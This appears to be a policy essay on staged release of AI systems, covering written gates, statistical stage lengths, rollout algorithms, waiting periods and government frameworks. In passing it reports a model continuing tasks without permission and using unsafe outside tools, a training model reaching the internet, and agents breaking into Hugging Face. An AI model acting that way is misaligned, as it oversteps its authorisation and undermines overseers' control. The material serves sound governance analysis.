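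Partial restrictions can cause resentment too. Wu reports that ChatGPT could switch models in the middle of a sensitive conversation, whichever model the user had chosen, and that such changes became part of the dispute over GPT-4o. With a visible notice, users would at least know that the answer came from a different model.

### When businesses depend on the model

Suppose an insurer uses the assistant to process claims and no longer employs the clerks who used to process them. Withdrawing the assistant would stop payments to the insurer's customers. The developer might face lawsuits or lose the insurer to a competitor, so it has reasons to keep the assistant running even if it doubts that the assistant is safe.

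This dependence lowers ρ. In the example, shutting down a harmful system saves 3 in the second period if nobody depends on it. If customers lose 0.3 from the disruption, the shutdown saves only 2.7, so ρ is 0.9 and the limit on μ is about 0.37. If their loss rises to 1.5 as more businesses come to rely on the system, ρ falls to 0.5 and the limit to 0.304. If their loss exceeds 3, even a planner who counts everyone's losses would leave the harmful system running. A developer should therefore answer its main safety questions before it admits businesses that can't easily stop using the system.

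Withdrawing a model is less disruptive when a fallback is ready. For the insurer, this could be an older model, or ordinary software and a few trained clerks. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers require such backups in contracts with safety-critical customers and tell those customers first when something goes wrong. But an older model may not accept inputs as long as those the insurer sends, or it may have the same flaw as the one withdrawn. The insurer can check for both problems by running on the backup one day a month.

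Contracts can also preserve a developer's ability to withdraw a model. OpenAI's *Deprecations* promises business users of its API at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, unless safety or legal compliance requires faster action. Without such an exception, a developer might have to choose between breaking a contract and leaving a dangerous model in service. During a trial, a developer can go further and promise customers access only until the next gate. Neither arrangement helps a customer who has no backup, so these contracts work best when combined with fallback models.

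### Pilot early, commit late

Businesses have their own reasons to avoid depending on one model too soon. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a firm that can deploy AI fully now, run a pilot, or wait. Full deployment has a cost the firm can't recover, and the installed system benefits from only part of later progress in AI. A pilot costs less and builds the firm's skill without committing it. Waiting is free, but the firm doesn't learn anything about its own use of AI.

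Suppose a firm's yearly surplus is its skill multiplied by the quality of its model, both of which are 1 today. Next year the best model will have a quality of either 1 or 4, with equal probability. Full deployment costs 1.5 and a pilot costs 0.2, and either raises the firm's skill to 1.3. A system installed now gains a quarter of any later improvement in model quality, and the discount factor is 0.9.

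| Choice | Value | Value if next year's models are better by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | 1.11 | 1.40 |
| Run a pilot | 1.47 | 2.55 |
| Wait | 1.13 | 1.80 |

The pilot is better than waiting because it costs 0.2 and builds skill worth 0.54. Faster progress makes all three choices more valuable, but it helps immediate deployment least, since the installed system can't use most of the improvement. Deploying now would be best if the firm could easily replace the model inside its system and capture more than about 45 percent of later progress.

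Being able to replace a model also makes it cheaper to stop using a harmful one, so the firm's interest and the public's partly coincide here. But Tewari considers only the firm's profit. An insurer can learn from a pilot how to process claims more cheaply without learning whether the assistant wrongly rejects claims from people who are too ill to complain.

### Harm from delay, and rivals who don't wait

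Delay can do irreversible harm too. If an AI system would help doctors prevent 20 deaths a week, a six-week delay would lead to 120 preventable deaths. So a developer can't justify waiting just by pointing out that release might cause permanent harm. Waiting does leave the developer free to release the system next week, though, while withholding the weights is no longer possible once they are published.

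Irreversibility also benefits users. Nobody can take open weights away from a clinic that has downloaded them, while Fable's customers lost access without warning. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticises the order that cut them off for creating uncertainty and disruption for customers everywhere. OpenAI hopes that open models will be especially useful in global health, where cost and privacy can rule out hosted ones. Defenders may also need open models. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026) reports that Hugging Face used them to investigate an attack because closed models refused to help.

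Withholding a model may do nothing to prevent harm if people who want to do harm use a rival's model instead. OpenAI found that, on most of its biology tests, at least one existing open model came close to the specially trained version of gpt-oss, so it concluded that releasing gpt-oss wouldn't significantly advance what open models could do. This argument is reasonable for a single release, but it can also justify a long series of them. If each new model raises the danger by 10 percent and its developer compares it only with the last one, the danger is about 2.6 times as high after ten releases.

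The rival's model also provides some of the benefits that people would otherwise miss. If it would produce three-quarters of both the benefit and the damage anyway, the developer's release adds only 0.25 of benefit and 1 of damage. Both shrink by the same factor, so the limit on μ doesn't change. The argument for release is stronger when the rival's model would produce a larger share of the damage than of the benefit, for example because criminals will use either model but hospitals need the better one.

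Withholding a model can still gain time when rivals are some way behind. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by six months to a year. A developer that withholds a model good at finding software flaws may therefore give defenders several months to fix them, if it shares the flaws the model finds.

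## Rules for expanding, holding or withdrawing

The people who decide whether to move to the next stage usually want to launch, and they can easily read unclear evidence as good news. A developer can guard against this by writing the rules for each decision before the stage that leads up to it begins.

### What a written gate contains

A written gate specifies a harm and its tolerated rate, the evidence required, the minimum length of the stage, the events that trigger a halt, and who signs off. The table shows a possible gate for one harm, to be applied before the computer-using assistant expands from 50,000 to 1 million users.

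| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Harm and tolerated rate | The assistant pays the wrong recipient in at most one session in a million |
| Evidence required | No wrong payment detected in 4 million sessions, and monitor recall of at least 75 percent in tests with planted errors |
| Minimum length | 11 weeks |
| Halt | Three wrong payments detected in one week, one theft by an attacker, or a day without working monitoring |
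| Signature | The head of safety, whom the head of product can't overrule |

Each harm must be defined specifically enough that two people reviewing the same session will agree on whether it happened. "Unsafe behaviour" is too vague. Each harm also needs its own acceptable rate, since people will tolerate far more misplaced folders than misdirected payments.

The evidence can also include events that precede harm. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* recommends measuring an agent's steps, such as how often it violates a constraint, as well as its results, and choosing measures that suit the use. For an agent that makes payments, the developer could treat every attempt to pay without the user's confirmation as an early warning, even if the bank blocked it.

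If the assistant caused harm at exactly the tolerated rate, monitoring would detect three or more wrong payments in less than 1 percent of weeks, and two or more in about 5 percent. Halting at two may still be better if a halt only means that users make their own payments for a few days. A single theft is enough to trigger a halt, because other attackers can learn from it that the method works.

During a halt, staff investigate and then either restore the function or withdraw it. The gate should also include a rule for when the evidence is still unclear at the end of the stage. Otherwise the developer may hold for a year because nobody has to make a decision. For example, access could stay the same until somebody signs off on a change, but after 22 weeks the head of safety would have to choose between expanding access, changing the system and withdrawing the payment function.

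### How long a stage must last

By the rule of three, ruling out a harm rate above the tolerated rate *p* requires 3/(pr) sessions without a detected harm, where *r* is monitor recall. At *E* sessions a week, this takes 3/(prE) weeks. A harm in the last of these sessions may take the whole feedback delay of *L* weeks to come to light and lead to a fix. The stage should therefore last at least

3/(prE) + L weeks.

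People keep using the assistant during the last *L* weeks, but those sessions don't count yet, because their harms may still be hidden.

At a rate of one harm per million sessions, with 50,000 users and full recall, the minimum is 6 weeks plus the delay. At 75 percent recall, it is 8 weeks plus the delay, so a three-week delay gives the 11 weeks in the example. The next table shows the weeks of use needed at full recall, excluding the delay.

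| Tolerated harm rate | 1,000 users | 50,000 users | 1 million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 3 weeks | 10 hours | 30 minutes |
| 1 in 100,000 | 30 weeks | 4 days | 5 hours |
| 1 in a million | 300 weeks | 6 weeks | 2 days |
| 1 in 10 million | 3,000 weeks | 60 weeks | 3 weeks |

With 1,000 users, ruling out a harm rate of one in a million would take almost six years, so the first stage can rule out only common harms. With 1 million users, it would take two days, and the feedback delay would account for nearly all of the stage's length.

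These figures assume that sessions are independent. If each person's sessions are correlated as in the earlier example (ρ = 0.1), a stage with the same 50,000 people could not rule out a rate of one in a million, however long it lasted.

A gate that allows no detected harm will hold back many systems that are safe enough. A system whose true harm rate is half the tolerated rate has only a 22 percent chance of passing, and one whose rate is a tenth of the tolerated rate has a 74 percent chance. The developer should therefore use a sequential test to decide beforehand how much longer the stage will last if a harm is detected.

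The tolerated rate doesn't have to be the same at every gate. Suppose the developer will accept at most *H* harms a week in the next stage, and the next stage has *g* times as many sessions. The tolerated rate is then H/(gE), and the minimum length becomes

3g/(rH) + L weeks.

The length now depends on how much the developer wants to expand, not on how many users it already has. With ten tolerated harms a week and full recall, the assistant's three expansions (by factors of 50, 20 and 10) need 15, 6 and 3 weeks of use. Dividing the same growth into more, smaller expansions saves time only if the delay is short. With a one-week delay, going from 1,000 to 10 million people takes 27 weeks in the original three expansions, but only about 14 in six equal ones, each by a factor of about 4.6. With a twelve-week delay, the three expansions take 60 weeks and the six take 80.

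Under this approach, the first gate would allow one harm in 50,000 sessions and the last gate one in 10 million, so the developer has to tell early users that they face a higher risk.

### Letting an algorithm choose the size of the next stage

So far the developer has chosen the size of each stage and calculated its length. In *Balancing Risk and Reward*, Li, Mao and Bojinov (2023) instead fix the length of each stage and use an algorithm to choose how many people get the new version in the next one. They treat this as a "batched bandit" problem, a standard statistical problem in which somebody learns about an option by trying it on one group of people at a time.

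The method works as follows:

1. Before the release, the developer sets a loss budget, a risk tolerance (the highest acceptable chance of exceeding that budget) and a prior belief about how the new version will perform.
2. In each stage, the developer gives the new version to randomly chosen people and keeps the others as a comparison group. The loss is the difference between how the first group did and how the same people would have done without the new version. Nobody can observe this directly, so the method estimates it from the comparison group.
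3. After each stage, the algorithm updates its beliefs about both versions.
4. It then calculates, for a next group of any size, the chance that the total loss since the start will exceed the budget. It chooses the largest group that keeps this chance within the stage's share of the risk tolerance, up to half of the people available. If no group is small enough, nobody gets the new version.

The update is a weighted average. If the prior belief has mean *a* and variance *v*, and *n* people have had an average outcome of *y* with variance *s* between people, the new estimate is

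(a/v + ny/s) / (1/v + n/s).

Suppose the outcome is how many minutes the assistant saves a person in a week. The budget is a total loss of 500 minutes, the risk tolerance is 5 percent over ten stages, and 500 new people arrive in each stage. Splitting the tolerance evenly allows each stage a risk of about 0.5 percent. With a very vague prior (a = 0, v = 100) and s = 10, the algorithm gives the assistant to 13 people in the first stage.

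If those 13 people save an average of one minute more than the comparison group, the next stage has 250 people, the maximum. If they lose an average of one minute, the next stage still has about 140, because a loss of about 150 minutes, even with a wide margin of error, fits within the budget. The method is meant to reach a large experiment quickly while limiting the loss, and it doesn't require evidence that the new version is good.

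Li and colleagues tested the method in simulations. In four scenarios, with 5,000 runs each, the loss exceeded the budget about 1.2 percent of the time, below the permitted 5 percent, even when the outcomes didn't follow the bell curve that the method assumes. In a fifth scenario, the new version became worse with every stage, and the risk exceeded the limit because the method predicted each stage from the better results of earlier ones.

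They also applied it to summary data from a six-stage release at LinkedIn, with simulated individual users. LinkedIn's data scientists had not set a budget, but their schedule roughly matched the one the algorithm produced when it saved part of its budget for later stages. Saving some of the budget also helped in simulations of a version that starts out harmful and improves as engineers fix it, because enough was left to expand quickly once the fixes worked.

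This makes sense for a feature that might waste a few minutes of users' time, but its assumptions don't hold for catastrophic harms. Suppose the assistant saves each person one minute a week but causes a loss equivalent to a million minutes for one person in 100,000. The average net loss is nine minutes per user. A trial with 5,000 people has a 95 percent chance of containing no such loss. The data would then show only a small, steady benefit, and the algorithm would expand the release as fast as it could. The risk tolerance also limits only the chance of exceeding the budget, so exceeding it by a million minutes counts the same as exceeding it by one.

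Slow harms cause the same problem as a version that gets worse over time. If a harm takes twelve weeks to appear and each stage lasts one week, the algorithm may expand the release to its largest group before anyone notices the harm. The developer could make each stage as long as the feedback delay, but that gives up most of the method's speed. The method also assumes that one person's use doesn't affect anyone else, so it would miss a harm like an overloaded booking site, which affects the comparison group too.

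An algorithm of this kind is therefore useful for setting the pace within limits that people have chosen for other reasons. Developers and governments have used or proposed three kinds of limit, which require particular evidence, a certain amount of use, or a fixed amount of time.

### Evidence gates: OpenAI's stage reviews

OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. In November 2026 OpenAI set out different protections for each stage. Researchers keep models in isolated environments, then test their alignment and monitor them closely during internal use. Public release calls for protection against misuse and misalignment at a much larger scale. According to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, employees can let an internally deployed model use the wider internet, Slack and the company's code, so passing the first review gives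 a model more permissions as well as more users.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. A model with "High" capability in a dangerous field needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and one with "Critical" capability needs them during development too. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, 2026, classified Astra as the company's first model with Critical capability because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

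Later that month OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor model it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and telling users what work it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model could continue a task without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools even when this could be unsafe.

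The model was also less prone than earlier ones to "laziness", or giving up before finishing a task. Jain described a trade-off between the two, since a model that pushes through obstacles is more useful, but some obstacles are there for a reason. A gate based only on task completion would have favoured GPT-6.1 Astra, much as thumbs-up ratings had favoured the sycophantic GPT-4o.

OpenAI said it would investigate what had caused the decline and keep refining the underlying model. The decision came a day before its annual developers' conference, so it is good evidence that the gate can stop a launch at an awkward moment. However, the decision was probably easier for OpenAI than it would have been a month earlier. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* reports that the company had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two more GPT-6 models the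 week before, and that it expected to release others soon.

An evidence gate protects against dangers that somebody knows how to test for, and it doesn't let a model through just because time has passed. But outsiders may not know what the gate requires. OpenAI didn't say publicly what score would have passed, so outsiders can't tell how far GPT-6.1 Astra fell short or whether the next model will face the same standard. A developer can also keep testing new versions until one passes by luck, just as it could keep waiting for a clean week. Training a model on the kind of case it failed may improve its score more than its behaviour, so the final test should use new cases that the training team hasn't seen.

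Outside reviewers can make these rules harder to game. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, who will examine its models during training and internal use. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes the terms for one of them, Apollo Research. Its six-person team will work at OpenAI for four months and check claims about matters such as whether models have tried to subvert their safeguards. OpenAI can ask for confidential information to be removed from the reports, but it can't ask for a finding to be removed just because it is unfavourable. thezvi welcomes the arrangement but points out that it falls short of an earlier promise to give evaluators the same access as employees.

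A gate at public release does not address the risks a model poses while it is still inside the company. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, argues in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that internal use can lead to misuse or misaligned behaviour, and that someone could steal a powerful model's weights even if nobody is using the model. It therefore recommends earlier testing. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against delaying only the public release while development and internal use continue.

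OpenAI has begun to apply the idea to training as well. After a model in training reached the internet on September 20, the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to ITHome. Eight days after the incident, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should not continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward) without structured safety documentation. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. The interim documentation could become a formality if staff write it after deciding to continue.

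### Quantity gates: California's rules for driverless cars

California requires a fixed number of test miles before a company can put driverless vehicles into public service. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted the current rules on April 28, 2026 (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). The rules also allow autonomous vehicles over 10,000 pounds for the first time in the state (Covington, *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment*, 2026).

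In California, a company must test its autonomous vehicles with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply for commercial deployment. The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* gives the details for the final step.

| | Light vehicles | Heavy commercial vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Miles in each test phase | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| Miles before a later change to the permitted operation | 25,000 | 250,000 |

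Low-speed vehicles need only 10,000 miles of testing before deployment. Heavy vehicles can complete up to 400,000 of their 500,000 test miles in another state if the company supplies the same reports that California requires for tests within the state. The company has to test throughout the vehicle's "operational design domain", the roads and conditions in which it is meant to drive.

A requirement of 50,000 test miles is easy to check, and it applies even to a company that is very confident in its cars. But driving that far without a serious crash shows only that the rate of such crashes is probably below one in 17,000 miles. The United States has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven. To show from test miles alone that its cars are no deadlier, a company would need about 250 million miles without a death, 5,000 times the requirement. The required miles can still expose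 frequent faults, such as cars braking for no reason or blocking a junction.

A mileage requirement also sets no minimum time. A hundred cars that each drive 100 miles a day would finish a phase in five days, perhaps without driving in any rain. A company could also drive most of its miles on its easiest roads. California's rule that tests must cover the whole domain makes this harder, but the deployment text sets no separate mileage for easy and difficult conditions. Similarly, the developer of an AI assistant could have paid testers run half a million sessions of an easy task, such as tidying folders.

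The company only has to certify that it has driven the required miles. The California DMV judges how the driving went separately, using data on collisions, sudden braking, and system failures or stranded vehicles. The company also describes its safety case, including cybersecurity and the risks of machine learning. The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that companies need only describe how their evidence supports the safety case, rather than submit all of it, because the full evidence could be very long and technical. This keeps the review manageable but makes it depend more on the company's own account.

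Reporting a count can become a formality, as it did with self-driving cars in California. Companies used to report every "disengagement", meaning every time autonomous mode was switched off during a test, even if the driver was only being cautious. The DMV dropped these reports because they gave no meaningful insight into safety. A company could have improved its figures by telling drivers to intervene less, which might have made the tests more dangerous. The new reports cover system failures that prevent the car from driving reliably.

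After granting a permit, the DMV can still limit a company's fleet size, locations, speed or driving in bad weather when public safety requires it. The DMV can thus return a company to something like an earlier stage without taking all of its cars off the road. Requiring extra miles for later changes is also a good model for AI. If the assistant becomes able to make payments, the sessions in which it could only draft emails shouldn't count towards the next gate.

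### Fixed waits before internal use

The simplest rule is to wait for a set number of days. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* quotes the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, under which at least 20 business days are appropriate for most model evaluations. Evaluators often get less time. Among recent models, GPT-5 apparently had the longest documented period. METR received access four weeks before the release and spent three of them on its evaluation.

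In November 2026 several people proposed similar waits before a company uses a new model internally. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests that a company send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights. The company could then use that version only for safety testing until a set number of days had passed. The wait would start at 10 days and might eventually rise to 90, because some problems, such as those involving memory or many agents working together, take longer to find.

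The company could keep training the model during the wait. annawang considered blocking this too but thought it would encourage companies to submit fewer versions for testing. The rule would cover only models substantially more capable than the last one to complete a wait, and companies that wrongly claimed an exemption would pay a penalty. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named version early, for example to counter a model that was already causing damage.

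Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed that all frontier developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model for AI research, and announced a 14-day wait at Anthropic. One aim is to slow the cycle in which each model helps build the next. Amodei had hoped that slowing down could gain a year or two. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate the effect with a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project. In their forecast, a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are short because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

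elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, tentatively rate such waits as about as good as limits on the computing power used for research, or slightly worse. They would ideally combine the two, because a limit on computing power slows research immediately while a wait has more long-term benefits.

If Gould and Bostock are right, the main benefit of a short wait is what testers find during it. The wait protects against a rushed decision, since no manager can shorten it to meet a launch date. It also gives slow tests time to finish. But testers can't see in two weeks how a model behaves on a task that takes two months. And if they run 2,000 sessions a day for 14 days without finding a problem, they can rule out only problems that occur more often than about once in 9,000 sessions.

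The waiting period can also pass without anybody doing useful work. A company could assign two people to a token evaluation, or send the auditor a new version every day so that one is always close to the end of its wait. Daily submissions are compatible with annawang's proposal and not necessarily bad, because any version the company uses will still be at least as old as the rule requires. But staff who expect to submit another version the next day may not test each one very carefully.

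Outsiders may also be unable to tell whether a company is really waiting. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic exempts safety, security and alignment work from its 14-day rule and decides for itself which projects count. A team improving a model's ability to find bugs could plausibly call this security work. The article also quotes Amodei's essay as saying that the six-week delay announced in November applied to the start of a training run, and objects that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original date. Filing a hash with an auditor would solve the date problem, but the auditor would also need usage logs to check what employees did with the model.

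annawang mentions that the wait could instead last until the company fulfils some condition. Combining the two would remove much of the temptation to sit out the days. For example, a company could have to wait at least 14 days *and* until named testers have completed a published list of tests. If the tests take six weeks, so does the wait.

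## Who sets the schedule, and with what incentives

A developer usually sets its own conditions for expanding a release and decides whether it has met them. It holds the logs that show how often its system causes harm, and it earns more as soon as it expands the release. It also bears only part of the harm, because many victims can't trace their loss to the system or win compensation for it.

In the earlier two-period example, a period of use brings a gain of 1 if the system is safe and a net loss of 3 if it is harmful. Without further knowledge, a planner who counts everyone's gains and losses would release the system if the chance of harm were below 25 percent. A company that receives the whole gain but bears only a quarter of the loss would release it at any chance of harm below 57 percent.

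Competition adds to the pressure to release early. Suppose two developers would each earn 10 if they both released today. If both first spent six weeks on safeguards, they would face fewer lawsuits and each earn 11. If only one of them waited, it would lose customers and earn 6, while the other earned 14. Each developer earns more by releasing today, whatever the other does, so both release today and earn 10, with weaker safeguards.

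Companies sometimes wait anyway, as Anthropic did when it announced a six-week delay in November 2026. Johnson reports that Anthropic also urged federal pauses in AI training, which would slow its rivals too. Developers may face legal trouble if they agree on a pace among themselves. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development.

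### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

In *Technology Speed Limits*, the economists Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo study what rule a regulator should set for a company that cares too little about harm. Their model makes these assumptions:

1. In each period the company chooses a scale, such as the number of users. It can raise the scale or leave it alone, but it can never lower it.
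2. The technology is either good or harmful. A larger scale brings society more gain if it is good and more loss if it is harmful.
3. Both learning by doing and learning by waiting can reveal which it is.
4. The company knows everything the regulator knows, and perhaps more.
5. Compared with society, the company gives more weight to gains or less weight to losses.

The regulator could tax growth, set a permanent cap, or combine several such rules. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that it should work out how fast it would expand if it ran the company itself, using only its own information, and set that path as a cap. The company pays nothing to grow up to the cap and can't go beyond it. They call this an "adaptive speed limit" because the cap for each period depends on what the regulator has learned by then.

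In the earlier case, an irreversible release has a 35 percent chance of harm, and the first users provide the most information. A planner would start with 13 percent of users and expand to everyone after a quiet period, which is worth 0.35 to society. A company that bears a quarter of the loss would release to everyone at once, which is worth −0.76 to society. If a regulator caps the release at 13 percent of users and lifts the cap only if no sign of harm appears, the company starts with 13 percent.

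The cap also leaves the company free to go more slowly. If private tests raised its estimate of the chance of harm to 90 percent, even this company would release nothing, and society would be better off. In general, news bad enough to slow down a company that cares too little about harm is also bad enough for society to want it to slow down. The worst case for the regulator is a company that knows nothing the regulator doesn't. The regulator then gets the release path it would have chosen itself, and no rule can guarantee a better result.

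Some other rules give the same guarantee, such as the same cap with a subsidy for reaching it. But the regulator would later want to drop the subsidy, because the subsidy encourages the company to expand despite private doubts. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, if the number of possible scales is finite, the adaptive speed limit is the only rule with this guarantee that the regulator never has a reason to replace. This is useful because a company that expects a rule to change may try to influence the change, for example by growing as fast as it can before the regulator tightens the rule.

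The result still holds if people can make a harmful technology safe over time, as long as doing so doesn't become easier at a larger scale. In that case, the cap also gives people time to add safeguards.

The biggest practical difficulty is getting reliable information to the regulator. In the model, the developer can't hide or distort what the regulator sees, but in reality most evidence about harm comes from the developer's own logs. If the cap rises whenever the developer reports few incidents, the developer has a reason to look less hard for them. The regulator therefore needs some evidence of its own, for example from planted test attacks.

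The assumption that scale can't fall is also too strong for a hosted assistant. If the developer can withdraw the assistant and undo most of the harm, a cap designed for irreversible releases will keep too many people waiting. The assumption fits better when businesses depend on the system or the developer publishes its weights.

A limit on deployment speed can't make an overly cautious company move faster. A developer may hold back a useful system if it fears lawsuits more than society fears the harm. The model also has only one company, so it doesn't cover a foreign rival expanding while the domestic company waits.

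Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them. They think the 2023 call by many public figures to pause large AI experiments now seems premature, since stronger systems hadn't caused significant harm and had taught people a lot. They wrote this in June 2026, the month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

### The June 2026 executive order

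On June 2, President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that created a voluntary way for the US government to see powerful models early. It gave agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of hacking ability and to design a framework with developers. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

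A developer that takes part can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", which the government helps choose. The order therefore suggests releasing a model in three stages, first to the government, then to partners, then to the public. But it doesn't specify how long the partner stage should last or what evidence is needed to end it. It also covers only models with advanced hacking ability, so it probably wouldn't apply to an update like the sycophantic GPT-4o.

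According to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026), the period was 90 days in earlier drafts. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026) reports that Trump withdrew an earlier version over concerns about US competitiveness. Thirty days is about as long as METR had with GPT-5 before its release, so it is long enough for a serious evaluation but too short to study harms that take months to appear.

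CAISI, the government's testing body, was already evaluating models before the order. In May, Gold (2026) reported in *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models* that the three companies had agreed to tests before release and that CAISI would also test models afterwards. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then. But Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, pointed out that CAISI has far fewer staff and much less computing power than the companies whose models it tests.

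### The release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-5.6 openly in late June, before the new framework existed. The administration asked it to stagger the release, and on June 26 the company opened a limited preview for about 20 partners. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes them as trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". NDTV Profit reports that the government had approved their names. *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026) reports that Altman told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer".

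OpenAI complied but said this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from users, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad. TechCentral reports that Altman had no problem with extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers".

CAISI evaluated the model while OpenAI's technical staff answered questions in Washington. Quartz (2026) reports that the commerce secretary, the treasury secretary and the national cyber director took part in the approval. Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" in which officials raised concerns and OpenAI resolved them. The administration approved a broad launch on July 8, and OpenAI began the general release the next day, 13 days after the preview started.

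OpenAI wanted to learn from the preview whether its safeguards stopped misuse and whether legitimate users could still work efficiently. Twenty organisations can probably answer the second question fairly well, but they are much less useful for finding rare harms. If each had given the model to 100 people who ran ten sessions a week, the preview would have produced about 37,000 sessions. Even if none involved harm, the result would have ruled out only harm rates above about one in 12,000, by the rule of three. The partners were also unlikely to attack the model as criminals would.

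OpenAI had to learn much about its safeguards later. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on the day of the general release, says that the safeguards against hacking on Sol, the strongest version, blocked about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models. OpenAI expected some of this blocking to interfere with harmless work and planned to improve the safeguards based on real use. Anthropic had taken a similar approach with Fable 5.

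CAISI could have tested the model's hacking ability without any outside customers. The restriction limited the damage an undiscovered problem could cause during the testing, but a cap on the number of users would have done the same. The government also didn't publish the evidence it required, so outsiders can't tell what would have kept the model in preview longer.

### A secret framework and a public accord

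The administration and the major developers agreed on the framework at the White House in early August. Fortune (2026) reports that the government didn't plan to publish it, so the public doesn't know which models it covers, what the thresholds are or who the trusted partners are. On September 9, a group of advocates asked the president to release it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that the framework was still secret in mid-October.

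The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on September 29, is public but general. The signatories promise internal controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor, and a board committee to oversee the results. According to National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*, the accord isn't legally binding, sets no penalties, and puts no agency in charge of compliance. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that companies should monitor their models during deployment as well as training.

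On December 3, the companies and the government set dates for these commitments. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company will form its team and hire its auditor by the end of the year. The companies committed to minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027, and aim to have their board committees review compliance by then.

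None of these commitments limits how many people can use a new model or requires evidence before a company widens access. They could still make staged releases more reliable if companies chose to use them that way. For example, an auditor could plant harmful sessions to measure what share of them the monitor catches, and the board committee could refuse to approve an expansion until the auditor had done so.

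### Europe's code and the deadlines for reporting incidents

Developers can follow the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's examples of safety measures include limiting access to vetted users at first, widening access gradually based on monitoring after release, and initially withholding the model's weights. Developers can choose other measures if those keep the risk acceptable. The code commits them more firmly to monitoring after release, which can include collecting user feedback and giving outside evaluators access. It doesn't set a minimum length or maximum size for a stage.

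The code also has deadlines for reporting serious incidents, as do laws in California and New York.

| Rules | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| California | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York, from January 1, 2027 | 72 hours |
| EU code | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm |

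California's ordinary 15-day deadline for reporting an incident is longer than some stages. GPT-5.6 and Gemini 4 Argon each reached the general public 13 days after their limited release. A developer that discovered an incident on the first day of such a stage could report it two days after the wide release and still meet California's deadline. New York's deadline would leave officials about ten days to respond before the wide release. Under either deadline, officials would usually receive a report before a stage as long as the computer-using assistant's 11 weeks ended.

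The state laws require reports only of critical incidents, such as an injury caused by loss of control over a model. The assistant could send many payments to the wrong people without the developer having to report it. Neither state requires a developer to stop expanding while officials read a report. A developer could add such a pause to its own gate by staying at the current stage until it has reported and investigated any serious incident.

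### Safety frameworks that change without notice

Most gates are still voluntary, so their value depends on whether developers keep to them. OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence that they sometimes do. But a developer can also comply with a gate by changing its requirements.

Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, compared successive versions of the large developers' safety frameworks with what the companies said about the changes. Eight revisions came with some explanation. They contained 392 material changes, such as changes to a threshold, to who must act, or to how firm a promise is. For 64 percent of these changes, the explanation didn't tell readers that the particular commitment had changed and in which direction. In about half of those cases, it at least mentioned the general type of change. For 30 percent of all the changes, it gave no indication.

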